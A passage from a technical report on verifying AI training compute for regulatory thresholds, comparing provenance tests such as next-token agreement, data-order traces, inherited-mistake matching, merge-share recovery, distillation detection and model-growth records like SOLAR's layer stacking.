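The derived models were ordinary fine-tuned versions. The team expects the test to weaken after heavy retraining, but argues that developers rarely go that far because the cost would approach that of training from scratch. This reasoning doesn't hold for compute structuring, in which job B alone uses as much compute as all the training before it. The collections don't show how the test would perform on such a job.

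### Which models to use as controls

With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on collection A and below 10 per cent on collection B. Collection B includes models for specialised tasks such as coding and medicine, for which a general model is a poor control. Two unrelated coding models will agree with each other more than either agrees with a general model, so the verifier needs another coding model as a control.

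Shared training data has a similar effect. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this by comparing two models from Pythia, a family of open models. One was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other was trained separately on a copy without duplicate documents.

| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Matching next tokens |
|---|---|
| A fine-tuned version of it | 82% |
| The independent model trained on the copy without duplicates | 80% |
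| Another fine-tuned version of it | 77% |
| The most similar of ten controls | 65% |

The independent model agreed with Pythia 1.4B more often than one of Pythia 1.4B's real descendants did. The next-token test would have wrongly linked the two independent models, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The comparison was hard because the prompts came from the Pile and none of the controls was a Pythia model. A larger set of controls might have prevented the error. In collection B, which includes several Pythia models as controls, two separately trained versions agreed on 62 per cent of prompts, while base models agreed on about a third on average.

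A developer that trains several models in a row will probably use much the same data for each. Even if it truthfully declares that models B and C had separate random starts, the two models' answers could agree far more than those of models from different companies. To avoid a false accusation, the verifier would need control models that the same developer trained on the same data from other random starts. Hardly anyone has such a spare model at frontier scale. The weight test of Zhu and colleagues avoids the problem because it treats models with different random starts as independent, even if one is distilled from the other. An output test could link a distilled student to its teacher, although the European Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

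Controls that are too similar to the candidate parent cause the opposite error, a missed parent. Suppose the verifier lists both A's and B's checkpoints as possible parents of C, and C agrees with B on 70 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with A on 69 per cent. The gap is too small to be significant, so the procedure would report no parent, although C descends from both. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most existing methods either judge one pair at a time or choose the single most similar candidate. For a chain of jobs, the verifier should test each earlier checkpoint separately and keep the others out of the controls.

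### Traces of the order of the training data

A language model retains its most recent training data best and keeps only faint traces of older data. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier text still shows through later writing. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random. A model from a separate run can't reflect that order, even if its developer used the same documents.

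The null hypothesis is that the suspect is statistically independent of the parent's training run. The verifier tests it as follows:

1. Take random extracts from the parent's training data, and note when the parent saw each one.
2. Find the probability that the suspect assigns to each extract.
3. Divide by the probability from an independent reference model, so that an extract that is simply easy to predict doesn't look like one the suspect remembers.
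4. Rank the extracts by this ratio and by their place in the training order, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The correlation should be near zero for an independent model and positive for a descendant. In the experiments it was only between 0.001 and 0.1, but even a small correlation is convincing with enough extracts. With 100,000 extracts, a correlation of 0.02 is 6.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 10^-10.

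The team tested 29 public models derived from Pythia, using 100,000 extracts of 64 tokens for each. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower for all but four. For 12 models derived from AI2's OLMo models, tested with 1 million to 5 million extracts, the p-value was always below 10^-4. Six models that had trained on neither of the two Pythia data orders all had p-values above 0.1, so the test gave no false alarms.

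The four weaker results all came from the smallest size tested, 1.4 billion weights. Fine-tuning had hidden the origin of three of those models, but it had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation for one Pythia model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which says that the model trained on the data without duplicates. The model's answers showed no trace of the order of that data but matched the order of the full dataset, with a p-value of about 10^-60.

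Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested a model after long continued training, using the data order from the first 70,000 steps of a Pythia run and the checkpoint from step 140,000, when the run had doubled in length. The p-value was about 2 x 10^-66. Job B adds the same proportion to job A, so this experiment is closer to the four-job example than any fine-tuning result. Larger models gave a stronger signal than smaller ones, but the largest in this comparison had only 6.9 billion weights. The test also worked on two OLMo models trained for another 544 billion and 2.3 trillion tokens, but it needed 64 million and 256 million query tokens, respectively.

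The choice of reference model affects the result much as the choice of controls does in next-token matching, but a poor reference model only makes a real link harder to find. With 20 million tokens of queries to one Pythia model, the p-value was 8 x 10^-20 with a reference Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same data. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference and 0.21 with no reference model. A frontier developer is unlikely to have a near-identical model to offer, so a verifier would probably need far more queries.

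If the service returns only text, the verifier can give the suspect model the start of an extract and check whether it produces the correct next token. In a test of an unmodified OLMo model with 3 million extracts, one answer per extract gave a p-value of 0.00016. The team estimates that a test with 64 million tokens would cost about $180, based on one OpenAI model's prices in May 2025. But that test would take 56 million queries, which a company would probably notice.

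A verifier also needs the training order, which only the developer has. A developer that wanted to hide the link between B and C could supply a false order for B, which would make the correlation disappear. A developer that wanted to invent a shared ancestor, so that its compute is counted only once in a merged model, could sort the data by the suspect model's probabilities and produce a strong correlation. The p-values are therefore reliable only if the developer committed to the order before the verifier asked for it, as Shavit's transcript design requires. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as those from Wikipedia.

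### Inherited mistakes

Good models tend to give the same right answers, so a right answer is weak evidence of a model's origin. A wrong answer that few other models give is stronger evidence. *Stemma*, the method by Zhang and colleagues, is named after the family trees of manuscripts, which scholars work out partly from copying errors.

1. The verifier puts 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public exam-style benchmark, to the suspected parent. It asks each question four times and rotates the options, so that a preference for the letter A doesn't affect the result.
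2. It keeps the questions on which the parent chose the same wrong option in more than half of the orders. It drops those on which an unrelated background model usually chose that option too.
3. It ranks the remaining questions, giving priority to those on which the parent strongly preferred its wrong answer and the background model seldom shared it, and keeps the top 40.
4. It puts these 40 questions to the suspect in all four orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistake.

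In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was the parent. Its chat version agreed with it on 39 of the 40 chosen questions, while an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were much closer, at 32 and 21.

The method has no formal null hypothesis and gives no p-value, so the verifier has to choose a cutoff based on how unrelated models score. Zhang and colleagues did this with 56 public models in seven families, which included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. They compared 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. With a cutoff that allowed at most 1 per cent false positives, the method found 86 of the 98. One per cent of the unrelated pairs is only six, so the cutoff depends on a handful of models and might allow more false positives with other models.

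Even an actual false-positive rate of 1 per cent would be a problem in a wide search. If a regulator compared 100 checkpoints with 100 models on the market and 50 of the 10,000 pairs were related, it would find about 44 real links and about 100 false ones. The method is more useful for checking a particular suspected link.

The team also ran the next-token comparison on the same models, with 5,000 prompts. They used only the rate of agreement and left out the control models, so the results don't reflect the full procedure.

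| How the verifier queried the models | *Stemma*, true positives at 1% false positives | Next-token agreement, true positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| As each developer recommends | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| Plain text for every model | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| With changed system prompts, retrieved documents or sampling | 93.5% | 22.6% |

The low figures in the right-hand column come mostly from formatting. Chat services add text around a customer's message before passing it to the model, while a base model receives the message alone. The two models therefore get different inputs and continue them differently, even if their weights are nearly the same. The added text has less effect on multiple-choice answers, where the model picks one of four letters.

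The changed settings in the last row covered 1,260 pairs and included a long safety prompt, an instruction to play Stephen Hawking, an instruction to reason step by step, and several levels of sampling randomness. The team didn't change the weights, so the row doesn't measure the effect of further training.

At least one model in the benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, had gone through long continued pretraining, but Zhang and colleagues don't report its results separately. Such training might weaken this method in particular, because a model that keeps learning general knowledge should correct many of its earlier mistakes. The method also requires a parent that handles multiple-choice questions reliably, and the checkpoint from job A might not, since it is only a quarter of the way through training.

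### Developers who expect the test

Nikolić and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't know the test's prompts, controls or settings. They don't study developers who adapt to the test, but acknowledge that one could add noise to a model's answers to hide the resemblance. Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer may know the general method but not the 40 questions, and that it doesn't alter the model or the service to evade detection. Their questions come from a public benchmark, so a developer could train its model to answer that benchmark differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that verifiers mix questions from several sources or write private ones.

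Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test to work without secrecy, so its false-alarm rate holds even if a developer knows exactly how it works. However, the test isn't guaranteed to catch a developer who tries to erase the traces of a model's origin. The models they tested came from people with no reason to hide that origin.

These assumptions suit a licence dispute with a careless company better than compute structuring. A developer that splits a run into four jobs to stay under a threshold is deliberately avoiding the rules, and it controls the verifier's access to the model. It could refuse to return probabilities, limit the number of queries or send suspicious questions to a different model. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement, and recommend weighing them alongside development records and other technical evidence.

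### What a positive result leaves open

Next-token agreement is the same whichever model the verifier calls the parent, so it can't show which model descends from the other. *Stemma* treats any two models in the same family as related. Its benchmark counts a match between a chat model and its base model as a success in either direction, and also counts a match between two fine-tuned versions of one base. So if either method linked B and C, the verifier would still not know whether C continued from B or both started from A, and this is also hard to determine from the weights.

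The scores also can't be converted into a number of jobs or an amount of compute because, as with weights, they depend on the kind of data as well as the amount of training. *READER* (2026) mentions two newer methods, PhyloLM and LLM DNA, that use models' behaviour to study evolutionary relationships. Even a correct family tree would not give the FLOP for each branch, which would have to come from job records.

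The palimpsestic test could in principle give better evidence of which model was trained from which if the verifier applied it to each job's data separately. If C continued from B, C's answers should carry traces of the order of job B's training data. If C started from A instead, its answers should carry traces of A's order but not B's. B's model could not reflect the order of C's data, because B had finished before C began. This is an inference from how the test works, and the verifier would need a trustworthy data order for every job.

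Another of the team's experiments gives it some support. AI2 had published three versions of each of two OLMo 2 models, trained on the same data in different orders for roughly the last 1 per cent of pretraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated 640 tokens of text with one version and measured how probable that text was under each of the three. The typical p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight model, so the test usually pointed to the version that had generated the text. The results varied widely between trials, and in a similar experiment on very small models the signal faded after fine-tuning on as little as 1 per cent of the original training data.

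## Merged and distilled models: links to more than one parent

The tests described so far mostly look for a single parent, but a model can get its abilities from several. A developer can merge models by combining their weights, or distil them by training a new model on their answers. A merged model's weights still contain a portion of each parent's, so a verifier can look for the link there. A distilled student shares no weights with its teacher, so a verifier can look for the link only in the student's answers and in people's records.

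### Averaging two models

In the earlier merge example, a developer averages a code model and a science model trained from the same base. Suppose the code model has a 60 per cent share of the average and the science model 40 per cent. The table shows four invented weights from each.

| Model | Weights | Cosine similarity to the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.00, -1.00, 3.00, 1.00 | 0.9991 |
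| Code model | 2.20, -1.00, 2.90, 1.00 | 0.9995 |
| Science model | 2.00, -0.80, 3.00, 1.10 | 0.9988 |
| Merged model | 2.12, -0.92, 2.94, 1.04 | 1 |

The first merged weight is 0.6 x 2.20 + 0.4 x 2.00 = 2.12. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on a family of Thai-language models, rewrites this kind of average as the base plus a portion of what each parent learned afterwards:

merged = base + 0.6 x (code - base) + 0.4 x (science - base)

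Researchers call each difference in brackets a task vector. A developer can also add task vectors at full strength, or subtract one to remove a behaviour. In layer-wise merging, the shares vary from one layer to the next. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), which built merged versions of DeepSeek's models, merges only chosen parts of the network and can skip parts that barely differ between the parents. Parents can also differ in size. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) averaged Qwen models of different sizes without any training, although the results depended heavily on the pair and the shares.

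### Why the lineage becomes a graph

Merging two models of Beam's size takes two multiplications and one addition for each of 501 billion weights, or about 1.5 x 10^12 FLOP. A single H100 chip could do this in a few thousandths of a second. A cloud company that sorts jobs by their compute would not notice the merge, even though the merged model benefits from the training of both parents.

Much research on lineage assumes a simpler structure. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model except the root has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge, because listing a model once per parent would distort its statistics. That is sensible for counting models but would be a serious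 error in a compute register. The merge of the code and science models totals 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP. With one parent deleted, the register would show 8 or 9 x 10^24, which is under the EU threshold.

On the natural reading of the European Commission's guidelines, a parent that supplied 5 per cent of the merged weights counts as fully as one that supplied 95 per cent. The verifier therefore mainly needs to identify the parents. The shares help it tell a real parent from a closely related model.

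### Identifying the parents from the weights

*AttnDiff* (2026) compared a merged model with its three parents, each with about 7 billion weights, and found plain cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. *FNF* (2026) also traced a merge of the same three models to its origin, by comparing patterns of activity inside the models.

These scores don't prove which models were merged. In the table above, the base scores higher than the science model, although the developer averaged only the code and science models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the parents of a merge are usually fine-tuned from the same base and already have a similarity of 0.99 or more to each other. A sibling that had no part in the merge could therefore score almost as high as a real parent.

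Subtracting the base from every model removes most of this problem. In the example, the similarity between the merged model's changes and the code model's is 0.83, and for the science model it is 0.55. If two parents changed by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the similarity to a parent with share λ is

λ / √(λ² + (1 - λ)²)

That gives 0.71 for a parent with a 50 per cent share, 0.24 for 20 per cent and 0.05 for 5 per cent. Even 0.05 is well above the chance level for millions of weights, so it should be detectable if nobody has trained the model since the merge. The calculation needs the base model, which a developer may not have handed over.

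### Recovering the shares

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimates the shares by subtracting the base model's weights from the weights it has sampled and finding the shares that best reproduce the merged model's changes. It requires all the shares, including the base's, to add up to one. In the example, the merged model's first weight moved by 0.12 and the code model's by 0.20, which gives the code model a 60 per cent share. The merged model's second weight moved by 0.08 and the science model's by 0.20, which gives the science model 40 per cent.

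They checked the tool on three public models, two of them merges whose makers had published the recipe.

| Model | Published history | Recovered shares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Two parents, with shares that vary by layer | Within 0.05 of the recipe in every attention layer | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three parents: 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347, 0.291 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Derived from Monarch-7B alone | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

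The tool classified Monarch as ambiguous even though it had the parents' shares nearly right. To decide whether a model is a merge, it measures how much better a mixture of parents fits than the best single parent does. For an exact merge, the mixture removes nearly all of the remaining mismatch, and for a merge followed by fine-tuning it removes about 40 per cent. For an ordinary sibling it removes about 25 per cent by chance, so Bin Adil and Aamir set the minimum at 30. Monarch reached only 22, partly because its maker's method had randomly dropped some of each parent's changes, and partly because two of the parents had learned nearly the same things.

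This margin is small in cases of compute structuring. If light fine-tuning after a merge cuts the figure to 40 per cent, a developer that merged two checkpoints and then ran a job as long as job B would probably cut it to below 30 per cent. A rule could require developers to save the merged checkpoint before training resumes, so that the verifier can test a copy that later training has not changed.

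The method also depends on a complete list of candidates. When the list for AlphaMonarch included its more distant ancestors but not Monarch, the tool assigned a 44 per cent share to a grandparent. The tool correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but a verifier who took the shares as the proportions in which models were merged would have been misled. A developer could mislead a verifier in the same way by withholding one parent.

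### What a merged model's answers reveal

Output tests work less well on merges. *AttnDiff* also ran ProFLingo, which designs prompts to draw a particular answer from the parent and then tries them on the suspect. ProFLingo scored between 0.28 and 0.40 for the three parents whose weights had matched at 0.999.

The next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues can miss a parent if a control resembles it too closely. This could happen with an even merge if the verifier used one parent as a control for the other, because the merged model's next tokens might match both parents' equally often. Zhang and colleagues included seven merges among their 56 models but assigned each to a single family, so their benchmark can't show whether the test would find a parent from a second family.

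Some owners plant a mark in a model before release by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Experiments with these marks show how a signal fades as the parent's share of a merge shrinks. In *CTCC* (2025), a marking method called HashChain failed even when the marked model made up 80 per cent of the merge. *DNF* (2026) found that the same method's marks had largely disappeared once the marked model's share fell to 50 or 60 per cent, depending on how the models were merged. A sturdier design in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the mark over many answers and adds an error-correcting code, which kept it readable across nine merge ratios. Planted marks could reveal that a company had merged in somebody else's model, but a developer trying to hide its own checkpoint would have no reason to plant one.

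### Why distillation leaves no link in the weights

The teacher's text contains its word choices but no information about what each of its hidden units did, so the student develops its own arrangement of hidden units. This is why distilled students scored about the same as unrelated models in Thakur and Khoury's weight test, and why Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to any comparison of weights.

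A distilled model's weights may come from a different model than its teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1. *AttnDiff* reports on a similar case, FuseLLM, which combined Llama 2 with two other models through their outputs. FuseLLM's weights had a similarity of 0.9997 to Llama 2, 0.02 to OpenLLaMA and 0.00 to MPT.

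A verifier can use this difference to test a developer's explanation. Suppose an output test links models B and C, and the developer replies that C is only B's student. If so, B's training compute would not count toward C's total under the Commission's guidelines. The explanation is plausible if C's weights are unrelated to B's, but if the weights match, B's compute counts.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a distilled model's total should include its teacher's training. They object that DeepSeek-V3's developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without counting the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which they describe as V3's teacher. Their proposed rule would stop developers from shrinking a total by moving compute into a teacher, but a verifier would have to prove distillation, for which the evidence is much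 weaker.

### Finding the teacher from the student's answers

A student tends to pick up its teacher's habits of phrasing. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, detect this by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint of itself:

1. Collect answers from each candidate teacher to the same set of questions.
2. Measure how well the student predicts each answer, and how well the earlier checkpoint predicts it.
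3. Choose the teacher whose answers the student has become best at predicting.

For example, the earlier checkpoint's average error might be 1.20 on one teacher's text and 1.10 on another's. If the student's errors are 0.90 and 1.00, it has improved by 0.30 on the first teacher's text and 0.10 on the second's, so the verifier would name the first teacher. The earlier checkpoint serves the same purpose as the reference model in Kuditipudi and colleagues' test.

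The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the team distilled, and from ten candidates for all seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It works best when the verifier knows the student's parent. A regulator that had already registered B's checkpoint could use that checkpoint as the reference for C.

The result depended on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When the team hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and left only its final answers, the method never identified it as the teacher. This is an obstacle because many companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning. It was also harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the student's teacher. Accuracy was 83 per cent when the team set the cutoff using other students of the same teachers, and 61 per cent for teachers not used to set the cutoff.

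*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs no earlier checkpoint. SCOUT replaces each word in a model's responses with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb. It then measures how similar the student's counts are to each candidate teacher's, adjusting for how similar the candidates are to one another. The researchers tested it on 12 public models that various groups had trained further after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of questions. Rawat and colleagues' method did equally well on mathematics, but it identified the teacher for none of the 12 models on one set of conversational questions and for four on the other.

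A distilled model can have several teachers. Dream-7B learned from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jang and colleagues found that its writing had become more like that of both. The teacher's style can also override the base model's. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), two models distilled from GPT models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, wrote text that the paper's test attributed to GPT.

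Failing to detect a teacher is weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled from it. Jang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to recover, and that adding close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates sharply reduces accuracy. Detecting a teacher also doesn't show how much of the training text it generated. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after one small student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers. The Commission counts the compute that generated private training data, but these tests can't distinguish a few dozen examples from trillions of tokens.

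### Records of who taught whom

The compute a teacher model spent generating answers for a student has to come from records. If one company owns both models, its job records should show the chip time. If another company owns the teacher, that company's query logs may show who collected the answers. According to Rawat and colleagues, the large providers already look for distillation this way, using details of the requests and links between internet addresses. Logs can show that a customer collected millions of answers, but not whether it trained a model on them.

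Declarations can fill that gap if the developer is honest. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that an auditor could check, with a justification for everything left out. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) shows how long such a report might be. It used public documents to trace AI2's Olmo 3 Instruct to 409 earlier models, datasets and other items, up to eight steps back. It found 9,112 links across all the models it examined, and a third of them were supported by more than one type of source. Those totals are minimums because they leave out links that nobody documented.

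A hash of the training data, recorded by attested hardware when the job begins, would stop a developer from later submitting a different dataset with the teacher's answers removed. The hash wouldn't show who wrote the text, so an auditor would still have to compare samples of the data with the teacher's logs.

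## Larger models grown from smaller checkpoints

Unlike distillation, model growth reuses a smaller trained model's weights. The developer copies or computes a larger model's starting weights from them, then continues training. Suppose the developer in the four-job example enlarged B's final checkpoint before starting job C. C would load a file with a new hash and more weights than B's, so a verifier couldn't simply compare the two files position by position. The training from jobs A and B would still have shaped C's starting weights.

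### Why developers start from a small model

Developers grow larger models from smaller checkpoints to save compute. A large model that starts from random weights has to relearn what the developer's smaller models have already learned. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers routinely train small models to tune settings or run early tests, and often discard them. Growth recovers some of the compute used to train them.

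It is unclear how many companies grow larger models from smaller checkpoints. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) calls growth an "open secret" that many labs practise and few document. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski et al., 2026) describes it as largely absent from production. Several released models started this way, but companies seldom disclose the starting weights of their largest models, so a verifier can't rule it out for any of them.

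### Four ways to enlarge a model

Net2Net, a method from 2016, widens a layer without changing the function it computes. In the layer with two hidden units whose combined effect was 3 x 4 + 5 x 1 = 17, the developer copies the first unit and halves the outgoing weight of both copies. The sum becomes 3 x 2 + 3 x 2 + 5 x 1, which is still 17, and the network has an extra unit to train. The two copies would receive identical corrections at every step and stay identical, so the developer also adds a little noise. bert2BERT, from 2021, adapted this kind of growth to BERT, an early language model.

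Mallik and colleagues found that the larger model doesn't have to behave like the small one at first. Their simpler method sets

new weights = 0.4 x (old weights, padded with zeros to the larger size) + random noise

and it trained faster than Net2Net in their experiments.

The second operation copies whole layers. Progressive stacking, a 2019 method for BERT, put a copy of the trained layers on top of the originals, so that layers 1, 2, 3 became 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. For a small model that has already trained for a long time, Wang and colleagues prefer to put each copy right after its original, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. In their tests, this order began to give better results once the small model had seen about 20 tokens for each weight it uses to process a token.

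LiGO, from 2023, learns the rule for copying a small model's weights into a larger one. It computes the large model's weights as weighted sums of the small model's, and uses a few training steps to find good multipliers before normal training begins. It can add width, depth or both.

The fourth operation changes the type of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Models that use only a small share of their weights at a time, like Beam, are usually built this way. Sparse upcycling, from 2022, starts from an ordinary "dense" model and copies a layer's single block into every expert. The router starts out random, and Wang and colleagues report that developers typically need a lot of noise to make the copies specialise. They found that noise of about 1 per cent was enough for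 a model that already has experts and a trained router.

Alibaba built Qwen1.5-MoE from a dense model with 1.8 billion weights, dividing that model's blocks among the experts instead of copying them whole. According to Shravan, Qwen1.5-MoE matched a dense model with 7 billion weights for about a quarter of the training cost. Shravan's LightningLM grew from 1.78 billion weights to 5, 9 and finally 120 billion on single machines with eight chips. Shravan's report shows that this growth is feasible, but not how much compute it saved, because it doesn't compare LightningLM with a model trained from scratch.

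### How SOLAR 10.7B got its 48 layers

The South Korean company Upstage made SOLAR 10.7B from Mistral 7B, a French company's model with 32 layers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, describe the procedure:

1. Make two copies of the 32 layers.
2. Remove the last eight layers from the first copy and the first eight from the second, leaving 24 in each.
3. Put the second copy on top of the first, which gives 48 layers.
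4. Continue pretraining the result.

| SOLAR's layers | Starting weights from Mistral 7B's layers |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| 9 to 24 | 9 to 24 |
| 25 to 40 | 9 to 24 |
| 41 to 48 | 25 to 32 |

SOLAR started with two copies of layers 9 to 24 of Mistral 7B and one copy of every other layer. Where the copies join, layer 24 passes its output to a copy of layer 9, which had been trained on input from layer 8. Stacking two complete copies of the model would have created a larger mismatch, because layer 32 would have fed layer 1. SOLAR's performance fell below Mistral 7B's immediately after the copying, then recovered quickly with further training. Kim and colleagues think the smaller mismatch helped it recover.

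SOLAR's finished base model averaged 66.0 on six standard tests, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B and 65.9 for Alibaba's Qwen 14B. These comparisons don't measure the compute saved. Measuring that would require comparing SOLAR with a model of the same size trained from random weights.

The recipe is easy to reuse. *XMainframe* (2024) applied it to a 30-layer DeepSeek coding model, cutting six layers from each of two copies to make a model with 48 layers and 10.5 billion weights.

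### How much compute growth saves

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects savings from earlier experiments, most of which compared a grown model with one of the same size trained from scratch. It summarises the range as 20 to 76 per cent.

| Method | Model | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training (2022) | Language models | Up to 22% |
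| LiGO (2023) | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% |
| LiGO (2023) | BERT-Base | 44.7% |
| Mango (2023) | BERT-Base | 39.2% |
| Mango (2023) | GPT-Base | 59.9% |
| Mango (2023) | DeiT-B, an image model | 76.4% |

The top of the range comes from an image model, and the highest figure for a language model is about 60 per cent. The models are also small by current standards, with about 110 million weights in BERT-Base and about 350 million in GPT2-Medium. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experiments weren't designed to measure savings for a regulator.

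Mallik and colleagues tested the limits more systematically, using language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights. They widened each small model by different factors and compared the result with a model trained from scratch on the same budget of 10, 20 or 30 tokens per weight. Doubling the number of weights gave the most reliable gains. Beyond a certain growth factor, starting from scratch worked just as well. The advantage of widening also shrank as the budget grew and was clearest at 20 tokens per weight or fewer.

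If the same pattern holds for larger models, growing a model from a smaller checkpoint would save little compute in a long frontier run. Beam's pretraining used about 47 tokens for each of its 501 billion weights, or about 1,000 for each weight active on a given token. Both figures are outside the tested range, and the tests used dense models, so this is only a rough indication.

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, and how their results compare with training from scratch depends on whether the small model's compute is counted. They doubled a mixture-of-experts model from 3 to 6 billion weights, starting from 12 different checkpoints, and trained each enlarged model for another 3 x 10^20 FLOP. The one grown from step 88,000 reached an average accuracy of 49.0 per cent on standard tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for a model trained from scratch with 3 x 10^20 FLOP.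 By their figures, training the small model to step 88,000 had already taken about 1.5 x 10^21 FLOP, five times as much as the training that followed.

When Wang and colleagues fixed the total instead, so that a model grown from a later checkpoint got less training afterwards, most grown models did about as well as the one trained from scratch or slightly better. Those grown very late did worse. They advise using at least roughly as much compute after growth as before it.

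A model with 17 billion weights was first trained on about 600 billion tokens, using 7 x 10^21 FLOP. Doubling its layers from 28 to 56 gave a model with 35 billion weights, which was trained on another 300 billion tokens. Doubling the experts from 96 to 192 then gave a model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on 100 billion more tokens and reached an accuracy of 64.2 per cent.

| Comparison for the 70-billion-weight model | Advantage |
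|---|---|
| A model from scratch, given only the compute spent after growth | 6.2 points |
| The 17-billion-weight model, trained further to the same total compute | 3.0 points |

The savings therefore held at 70 billion weights if the small model's training compute is left out. Neither comparison shows how a 70-billion-weight model trained from scratch would have performed with the total compute. Training the 17-billion-weight model also used less than a thousandth of the compute set as the EU threshold.

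### A signed record of the growth step

Growing a model breaks a chain of hashes in the same way as a merge or a change of file format, so it needs a signed record that links the small model's hash to the enlarged model's hash. The record should also contain the program that enlarged the model and its settings. If the program only copies layers, a verifier that has the small model can repeat the step in minutes and compare hashes. If it adds noise, the verifier also needs the random seed. If it learns a map from the small model's weights to the larger model's, as LiGO does, the verifier needs a short transcript of that training.

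Hashing each layer separately would reveal the copying even without the parent's weights. SOLAR's 48 starting layers would have only 32 different hashes, all matching Mistral 7B's. Continued training would normally change every hash. The LLaMA Pro growth method is an exception because it trains only the inserted layers, as *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) explains. The original layers stay unchanged, so their hashes should still match the parent's in the finished model.

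Even a developer that publishes a model's lineage may not have these records. Shravan describes the growth of LightningLM in detail, but notes that some claims rely on training-session notes that were never saved to durable storage.

### Matching copied layers to their source

Without a record, a verifier can compare each layer of the suspected grown model with every layer of the candidate parent. Immediately after growth, layers that were simply copied match exactly. In the shrink-and-pad method of Mallik and colleagues, the old weights sit in one corner of each larger matrix, scaled to 40 per cent of their original values and mixed with noise. The typical weight in Wang and colleagues' small model was about 0.034. With weights of that size and a layer 1,024 units wide, the corner's cosine similarity to the original would be about 0.4. That is far above chance, so the link would be obvious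 until training obscured it.

Comparing a stacked model's own layers could also reveal how it was made, even without a candidate parent. In SOLAR, layers 9 through 24 started out identical to layers 25 through 40, respectively. In a model trained from random weights, no two layers should start out related, so a run of matching pairs would suggest growth from an undeclared checkpoint. This is an inference from how the layers were copied, and how long the resemblance lasts as training continues is an open question.

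Stacking can also leave a trace in the size of the weights. In the long-trained models that Wang and colleagues examined, weights tend to be larger in later layers. When they stacked two copies of a 20-layer model, the average size fell from 0.0356 to 0.0323 at the join, a drop about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. After 16,000 more training steps, the drop had shrunk from 0.0033 to 0.0006. Copying each layer in place left no such drop, so a developer that wanted to hide growth would choose that method.

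### Provenance tests on grown models

Researchers have designed one test of common origin to cover grown models and have run another on them. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, include upcycling among the relationships their method should detect. The method starts with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token:

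1. Find the tokens that both models share.
2. Calculate the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's.
3. Find the reordering of columns closest to that rotation.
4. Calculate how likely such a close match would be by chance.

The last step uses

p = d! x e^(-T²/2)

where d is the length of each token's list and T measures how closely the rotation matches the reordering, up to a maximum of d. The factor d! allows for the number of possible reorderings. If d is 2,048, a T of 165, only 8 per cent of the maximum, already gives a p-value of about 2.5 x 10^-18. A T of 1,024, half the maximum, gives about 10^-222,000.

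The embedding table is a good place to look for a link between a small model and a larger one because adding layers or experts leaves the table's shape unchanged. But Zhang and Goldstein also treat two models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if neither continued the other's training. A 32-layer model and a 48-layer model of the same width could start with identical embedding tables if the developer reused a seed, so a verifier should confirm the link in other layers before adding the small model's compute.

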